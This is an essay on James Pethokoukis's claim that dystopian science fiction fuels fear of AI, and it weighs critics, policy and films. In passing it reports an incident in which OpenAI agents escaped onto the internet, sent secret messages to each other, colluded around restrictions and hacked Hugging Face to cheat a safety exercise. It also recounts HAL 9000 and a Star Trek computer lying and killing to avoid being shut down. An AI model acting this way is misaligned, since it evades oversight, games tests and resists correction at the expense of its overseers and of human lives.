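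The resemblance to *Dune* is limited. Herbert's rebels got rid of every thinking machine, while Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The ban might still reach further than he suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, applies it to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that some of today's models already do.

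The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, cite recent events as their reasons. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that the agents had been taking part in a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. Sanders and Casar also point out that people have used AI to create new viruses, and that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay work that became too dangerous. Sanders told reporters to think of a possible disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic.

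He held this position before the July incident. In March he drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a US Senate bill to halt data center construction. Its first finding was that "leading experts and industry leaders" had warned of catastrophe.

The sponsors had an actual breach to describe, and there is no evidence that either took the idea from Herbert. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, though, and Sanders's office chose to quote some cinematic messages from the agents, including "We should obey collective". Years of films about machine uprisings may well make such a line more frightening.

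The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, which, according to *Fortune*, has struggled to agree even on milder rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of Sanders's concerns, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Trump told the United Nations that same week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. A large majority of Americans think AI could destroy humanity, according to the *Politico* poll, but that opinion has so far had little effect on Congress.

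Pethokoukis's last example is Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco in April 2026. He had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" in writings that warned of human extinction and on the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The alias shows that he knew *Dune*, but not that the novel gave him his fear of extinction or led to the attack. Pethokoukis mentions the case directly after the Sanders bill, but the only connection he offers between them is that both resemble *Dune*.

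### What Pethokoukis would do instead

On the day Biden signed his order, Pethokoukis argued in the *New York Post* that the biggest danger from AI was hasty regulation. He called the idea that AI would take all our jobs "ahistorical" and the idea that it would kill us "science fiction". His model was Bill Clinton's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s, which he credits with making the most important internet companies American. He feared that agencies would turn voluntary guidelines into binding rules, and that Microsoft and Google would cope with them more easily than new competitors would.

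In the meantime he would rely on existing consumer-protection law and the courts, and deal with "specific issues as they manifest". He also wanted the government to pay for research into what good rules would look like. If time was short, he added, "a federally funded moonshot on AI safety would be worth consideration".

That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with his opening, because the country wouldn't need a moonshot to protect itself from a danger that was only fictional. Pethokoukis seems to have been less sure than he sounded. Many people who fear AI would gladly take the money, but they disagree with him about what companies should be free to do before the research is finished.

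Pethokoukis's advice to learn as we go suits technologies whose failures people can survive and study. Aircraft became safer partly because engineers investigated each crash. If a superintelligence could prevent people from correcting it, they might not recover from the first serious failure, so waiting for problems to appear would be a bad plan. This is the best argument for precaution, and his only answer to it in the article is to call the danger fictional.

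He has a stronger case against an open-ended pause. Under the Sanders bill, a president or Congress that liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts in the new department empty. Biden's order was much milder. It required companies to give the government their safety test results, but not to get permission before releasing a model. Someone who thinks officials should understand a technology before they regulate it might have welcomed the information.

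### Opponents who don't need a film

Many objections to AI are not about killer machines. Before Biden signed the order, labor and civil rights groups pressed the White House about harms that were already happening. Police using facial recognition had arrested the wrong people, for example, and the technology works less well for some racial groups than for others. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both oppose new data centers, though they agree on little else.

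Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, made a conservative case against AI in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, published in *Compact* in July 2026. Conti (2026) begins with polls in which Americans' attitudes "mostly range from ambivalence to horror", and notes that some observers blame poor public relations by the industry's leaders. Pethokoukis's theory about Hollywood is similar, since both explanations blame AI's image. As the title suggests, Conti is concerned with what AI is already doing rather than a future machine takeover.

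Pethokoukis (2026) replied in August with *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*. He understood Conti to be telling conservatives to oppose both current and future advances in AI, and wrote that he "couldn't disagree more". He described *Compact* as a home for postliberals, people on the left and right who reject much of the liberal faith in markets and individual freedom. He also quoted Stephanie Slade of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, who had called *Compact* an attempt at "a united illiberal front" that favored central planning.

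Describing the magazine's politics doesn't refute an essay in it, but it helps explain the disagreement. The postliberals Pethokoukis describes want the state to uphold traditional ways of life, even if that somewhat limits the markets and growth he values. They could still think AI is bad for the country after watching optimistic science fiction such as *Star Trek*.

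## The call for optimistic science fiction and the replies to it

Pethokoukis still thinks hopeful stories could win over many of the people who now resist new technology. When the interviewer from Human Progress asked what he would tell someone afraid of losing a career to a machine, he said he couldn't promise a society in which nobody ends up worse off. He said people need to believe that they can adapt, with training if necessary, and that their children will have less to fear from pandemics and asteroids.

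Pethokoukis wants fiction to help people picture the future because he is asking them to believe a lot about a world nobody has seen. His book, as quoted by The New Atlantis, calls for "an image of the future that nudges society toward action". But he also told Human Progress that people must believe "factually" that the disruption is worth it. A film that makes the future look attractive can't show a truck driver that retraining will lead to a job. So even on his own account, the stories help only if growth and policy bring about the future they depict.

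### Fairs, a clock and rich patrons

Pethokoukis would like to bring back the world's fairs. He admires Futurama, a ride that General Motors built for the 1964 New York World's Fair. It took visitors past undersea cities and space colonies in about twenty minutes, so they could see what all the upheaval was supposed to lead to.

The fair is an awkward precedent, though. It closed in 1965, and by Pethokoukis's dates the optimistic era ended only eight years later. Millions of Americans had taken the ride, and the country still turned against big technology. The 1960s also had plenty of optimistic pictures of the future, which weakens the reply he could make that such pictures have to keep coming.

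His second idea is a "Genesis Clock". Since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the Doomsday Clock, whose hands show how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself. The clock originally covered nuclear war, and Pethokoukis complains that it now covers AI, pandemics and "everything". His clock would show how close the world is to dawn. He would set it by asking, for example, whether fewer people live in extreme poverty and how near we are to clean, cheap and abundant energy.

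A clock of this kind would at least have to follow the facts, and it could move backwards, but people might ignore it. In 2026 the keepers of the Doomsday Clock moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The reporter covering the change in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) wrote that he didn't need the reminder because he had been following the news. People who are doing well may likewise feel they don't need a clock to remind them of it, and people who aren't may not believe the clock.

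Pethokoukis has also suggested a grand project to inspire people as Apollo did. One candidate is a space elevator, a cable that would lift cargo from the ground into orbit, though he grants it may be impossible. According to *Standing Beside History, Yelling ‘Go!’*, The Dispatch's review of his book, he wants "Up Wingers with resources" to pay for "Up Wing content" themselves, since Hollywood "rarely makes" it.

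### *Star Trek*, *For All Mankind* and *2001*

His model for such content is *Star Trek*, in which explorers from a rich and peaceful Earth solve problems with science and good sense. NASA named its prototype space shuttle *Enterprise*, like the ship in the series, and most of the fictional crew came to its unveiling in September 1976. Pethokoukis mentions this alongside the examples of Bezos and Musk, which are good evidence that a hopeful story can give an ambitious child a goal. They are weaker evidence of how such stories affect the public, because millions of other children watched the same reruns and became the cautious voters he criticizes.

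*Star Trek* has frightening machines too. In "The Ultimate Computer", a 1968 episode that aired sixteen years before Skynet first appeared, Starfleet puts an experimental computer in charge of the *Enterprise*. The computer mistakes a war game for a real attack and kills everyone aboard another ship. It also kills a crewman who gets in its way when the crew try to unplug it. The Borg, introduced in 1989 in the same series as the gentle android Data, are half-machine beings who capture other species and absorb them into a single mind.

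None of this disqualifies the show by Pethokoukis's standard. In his newsletter, Faster Please!, he wrote that optimistic science fiction could have "plenty of dramatic tension" and still lead to "a better, although still imperfect, world". That standard is sensible, but some surprising films meet it. *Terminator 2* has a heroic robot and ends with its heroine facing the future "with a sense of hope". She is hopeful because she has just helped destroy the research that would have produced Skynet, and Pethokoukis presumably has a different kind of optimism in mind. The *Enterprise* crew also get rid of their dangerous computer and go back to running the ship themselves, but they keep exploring, with plenty of other advanced technology.

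*For All Mankind* came first in the newsletter's list of the five most optimistic shows on television. In its alternate history, the Soviet Union lands on the Moon before the United States, and the space race never stops. Pethokoukis asked the show's co-creator, Ronald D. Moore, whether losing the race to the Moon might have made Americans try harder. The podcast interview appears in The National Interest's *What if Russia Had Won the Space Race?*

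The Space Review found few apparent downsides in the show's version of history. A reviewer for the Jesuit magazine America (2022) saw a less comfortable history, in which a military confrontation on the Moon in the second season brings the superpowers closer to nuclear war than they ever came in reality. The reviewer also thought the show was really about what would have happened if "the era of Big Government never really ended".

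The show is an odd favourite for someone who told Human Progress that he didn't want a "department of the future" in Washington handing out five-year plans. The American Conservative's *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* goes too far in saying his book has "no hint at all" that the state could help with large future projects, since he wants much more public money for research. The show fits his policies on research better than it fits his general praise of markets.

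*For All Mankind* also fits his theory of culture badly. Its Americans build a Moon base because the Soviets are winning, not because somebody has shown them an attractive future. Pethokoukis knows that fear can work this way. He told Human Progress that if a Chinese company had released ChatGPT, Americans would have panicked as they did over Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, and that the fear of losing the AI race was helping his cause. So he doesn't object to fear when it speeds technology up.

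Moore's career also suggests that hopeful shows are scarce because writers need conflict, and a society that has solved its problems doesn't have much. He was a leading writer on *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, but according to The Space Review, he came to find the utopian vision of the show's creator, Gene Roddenberry, too constraining for the stories he wanted to tell. He later remade *Battlestar Galactica*, in which robots nearly exterminate the human race.

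Of Pethokoukis's readings, his description of *2001: A Space Odyssey* as "fundamentally" optimistic needs the most defending. The film gives it some support by showing humanity's progress from apes learning to use tools to an astronaut reborn as a new kind of being. But in between, HAL 9000, the computer that runs the ship, reports a fault that doesn't exist, reads the lips of two astronauts as they discuss disconnecting it, and kills four of the five people on board before the last one shuts it down.

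*2001* is hopeful about space and grim about AI. South China Morning Post's *8 Hollywood films where AI is front and centre* (2026) lists it alongside *The Terminator* among films that foretold the consequences of AI. Calling the whole film Up Wing hides its treatment of AI, which is the part that matters here. Someone afraid of Skynet is unlikely to be reassured by *2001*, in which a calmer machine kills people for much the same reason.

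### *Foundation* and the case for patience

In October 2026 Pethokoukis offered Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels as a saner guide to the age of AI than *Dune*. The mathematician Hari Seldon invents psychohistory, a science that predicts how very large populations will behave. He foresees the fall of a galactic empire and sets up a colony, the Foundation, to shorten the dark age that will follow. The colony periodically faces a "Seldon Crisis", a danger that looks fatal even though deeper forces are already carrying the colony towards recovery. In Pethokoukis's telling, the greater danger is that frightened people will act rashly and spoil the plan.

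He thinks the United States is now in something like a Seldon Crisis. Growth has been slow since the financial crisis, a pandemic and inflation followed, and 69 percent of Americans believe the country's best days are behind it. In his comparison, AI is the deeper force that will rescue the economy rather than the danger, provided people don't panic and stop it. He adds that AI could do this even if it never becomes more intelligent than people.

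Patience is wise in the novels only because Seldon has calculated that the danger will pass, and readers know he has. Nobody has done anything comparable for AI. Panic can do harm, and a worried country may well pass bad laws, but advice to stay calm doesn't help people much if they can't tell whether they are in a Seldon Crisis or an ordinary disaster.

Seldon's plan goes wrong in Asimov's own books. In *Foundation and Empire* (1952), a mutant called the Mule, who can control other people's emotions, conquers the Foundation. Psychohistory deals with masses of people and can't foresee one individual with unprecedented powers. When the Foundation's leaders gather to hear Seldon's recorded explanation of the crisis, he describes a civil war that isn't happening, while the Mule's ships are on their way. In a later sequel, *Foundation and Earth* (1986), a character realises that psychohistory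 also rests on an unstated assumption, that human beings are the only intelligent species. That assumption gives people worried about superintelligence a strong objection to the analogy.

The characters who do well in the early crises act as well as wait. In the first, the colony's official leaders trust the Emperor to protect them, and the mayor, Salvor Hardin, has to push them aside and deal with the threat himself. Pethokoukis could cite this, since he doesn't favour doing nothing and once suggested a federal program on AI safety. But Hardin succeeds by taking a danger seriously before his colleagues do, which is also how people campaigning for AI regulation see themselves.

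### Objections to the remedy

The Dispatch's reviewer shares many of Pethokoukis's goals, which gives his doubts some weight. He works at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, and was once a junior colleague of Pethokoukis. He likes most of the book's policies, but he isn't sure that thrilling images of the future come before a change in attitudes. They might follow it or have little to do with it. If they follow it, paying for more of them wouldn't change attitudes.

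He also thinks Pethokoukis turns to culture too quickly instead of arguing with the people who disagree. Critics of technology, he writes, have concerns that "can't always be assuaged by Netflix". People judge inventions individually and may like one but hate another. Conservatives, for example, might welcome Zoom because it lets parents work from home, but a film is unlikely to persuade them to accept artificial wombs.

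Some of their concerns are about money. In his book, Pethokoukis discusses the "Engels' pause", a stretch of the Industrial Revolution when English output grew but many workers gained little or lost their trades. He acknowledges that average inflation-adjusted wages for regular workers have risen only about 5 percent since the Nixon administration. The reviewer credits him for this but finds little in the book that would change those workers' minds. The training that Pethokoukis mentioned to Human Progress is at least the right kind of answer, but it is a policy whose merits don't depend on science fiction films.

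Robert Bellafiore, who reviewed the book for The New Atlantis, objects to the kind of future Pethokoukis wants people to imagine. Politics exists because people want incompatible things, and some of them have to lose. Bellafiore writes that in much of the fiction Pethokoukis praises, "government becomes administration", run by engineers and managers. The book ends by imagining the United States in 2076, where Bellafiore finds little for people to fight about.

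New technology often creates such fights. Bellafiore asks what conservatives should think about surveillance, extreme life extension and uploading minds into computers. Faster growth won't settle these questions, because people disagree about whether the results would be good. He says Pethokoukis treats religious conservatives' disgust at a *Brave New World* future as mere risk aversion. Someone who thinks designing children is wrong would still object if the procedure were perfectly safe.

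This criticism applies better to Pethokoukis than to *Star Trek*. In "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode, a scientist wants to take Data apart to learn how to build thousands more like him. Data refuses, and a court has to decide whether he is a person with a right to refuse or Starfleet's property. Safety and growth can't settle the case, and the episode doesn't present them as an answer. Pethokoukis could give such stories more attention than he does. They are hopeful because people still have hard disputes but settle them decently.

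Pethokoukis recognises that some people lose. He told Human Progress that driverless trucking was spreading in Texas but not in California because unions were stronger there, and that there will always be worried workers but "the rest of us shouldn't give in". This fairly hard political position is in tension with his hope that people will together create a future that everyone wants.

The historian Jill Lepore complains that technology leaders love science fiction but misunderstand it. In her 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, she accuses them of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals" (quoted in Business Standard, 2026). She isn't answering Pethokoukis, whom she doesn't mention in *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Scientific American's interview about the book.

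Lepore borrows an argument from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, an AI told to make paper clips pursues that goal so single-mindedly that it kills everyone. Chiang argued that modern corporations already behave like this. On this reading, the executives who worry about a ruthless machine are describing their own companies. Lepore says they prefer Robert Heinlein and Asimov to writers such as Octavia Butler and Ursula Le Guin.

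If she is right, Bezos and Musk are less reassuring examples of what fiction can do. A story may inspire someone to build things without teaching them anything about who should control what they build. But her account of their reading is too simple. She calls the writers they like "libertarian people from the 1950s", but Asimov was a liberal Democrat. And Musk's SpaceX named its floating landing platforms after spaceships in the novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist whose very optimistic fiction imagined kindly superintelligent machines looking after a society with no money.

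Dystopias may also do some good that Pethokoukis leaves out. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, a review of Lepore's book, Kavenna recalls Ray Bradbury's view that science fiction can prevent a future as well as predict it. Bradbury thought Orwell had made the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* less likely by imagining it so vividly, and Frank Herbert said something similar. Nobody can check this, because we can't see what would have happened if Orwell had written an optimistic book instead. Pethokoukis's claim that gloomy films have held back progress has the same problem.

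Finn gives a newer reason for wanting better stories about AI. Companies train language models on huge amounts of human writing, including stories about AI, and he argues that these stories shape how the models behave. He notes that Anthropic has trained some models on invented stories in which AI assistants give sound advice in ethically difficult situations. This use of hopeful fiction is narrower than the one Pethokoukis proposes, and it doesn't depend on persuading filmgoers. A company can test it by comparing a model trained on such stories with one that wasn't.

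### Can hopeful stories find an audience?

Others tried Pethokoukis's remedy years before he proposed it. In 2011, when the novelist Neal Stephenson lamented that the country no longer built big things, Michael Crow, president of Arizona State University, told him that science fiction writers were the ones slacking off. The exchange led to Project Hieroglyph, which asked writers to imagine ambitious technology that engineers could plausibly build within their lifetimes. Its 2014 anthology, *Hieroglyph: Stories and Visions for a Better Future*, included Stephenson's story about a steel tower twenty kilometres high.

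Some of the stories were good, and Cory Doctorow's won a major prize. The project may have encouraged some engineers, though nobody has built the tower. It was too small to show whether hopeful fiction can change the public's mood, and most readers of an anthology like this already care about technology.

Disney made a much bigger attempt the following year with *Tomorrowland*, whose plot is close to Pethokoukis's theory. A machine beams visions of the end of the world into people's heads, they come to accept it as inevitable, and the heroes have to destroy the machine so that people will start working on a better future. The film cost around $190 million to make and took about $209 million worldwide. Since cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales and marketing is expensive, Disney lost a great deal of money.

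This doesn't show that audiences dislike optimism. *The Martian*, about a stranded astronaut who survives by solving one scientific problem after another, came out a few months later and took in about $630 million. Many critics found *Tomorrowland* muddled and preachy. Its characters keep saying that people should be hopeful, while *The Martian* conveys optimism through its hero's practical work, such as growing potatoes.

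*Project Hail Mary*, adapted from a novel by Andy Weir, who also wrote *The Martian*, was another success in 2026. Ryan Gosling plays a scientist who travels to another star to find out how to stop an organism that is dimming the Sun, and befriends an alien with the same mission. The film opened with an $80 million weekend and had taken $420.8 million worldwide after three weekends, according to TheWrap's *The Optimism of ‘Project Hail Mary’* (2026). TheWrap's columnist saw in these results "an audience waiting to be fed inspiration, humor and daring".

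Hopeful science fiction can sell, at least when the story is good. Amazon, founded by Jeff Bezos, a wealthy *Star Trek* fan, has already paid for and released the kind of film Pethokoukis wants, *Project Hail Mary*. But ticket sales don't show that anybody changed their mind. Pew's survey that June found Americans about as worried about AI as they had been for three years, though this isn't a fair test because the film is about space and biology. The recent hits Pethokoukis cites make scientists attractive but do little to improve the image of AI.

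Hollywood isn't well placed to make optimistic films about AI. The same columnist writes that nobody she knows in the industry feels optimistic and that AI "hovers like a menacing cloud" over it. The writers and actors who would have to make such films are afraid of losing their work to AI.

In the autumn of 2026, filmmakers were turning to the people behind technology companies instead. Pandey (2026), in *Silicon Valley's horror shows*, describes four such films. Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning* portrays Mark Zuckerberg as sinister. *Musk* is a four-hour documentary, and another documentary follows Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, in the weeks before she went to prison. In Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, due in American cinemas on Christmas Day, Andrew Garfield plays Sam Altman as a power-hungry liar. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely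 Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found the film exhilarating as well as despairing, so a gloomy film can also be fun to watch.

Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, suggests that such films could harm the tech industry's plans for AI or backfire on Hollywood. Pethokoukis has roughly the same view of what films can do. Pandey instead thinks Hollywood is reflecting a disillusionment the public already feels. Her account fits these four films better, since all of them are about real people and most draw on events that had been in the news for years. It also supports the suspicion in The Dispatch that images follow public attitudes.

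The villains in these films are human beings, so a story about a lovable android wouldn't address the films' criticism. Someone who distrusts Altman or Zuckerberg may believe that AI could cure diseases and still not want either man to control it. The same distrust is a problem for Pethokoukis's plan to have wealthy Up Wingers pay for better stories. Many viewers would see a hopeful film about AI as an advertisement if someone who had made a fortune from AI paid for it.
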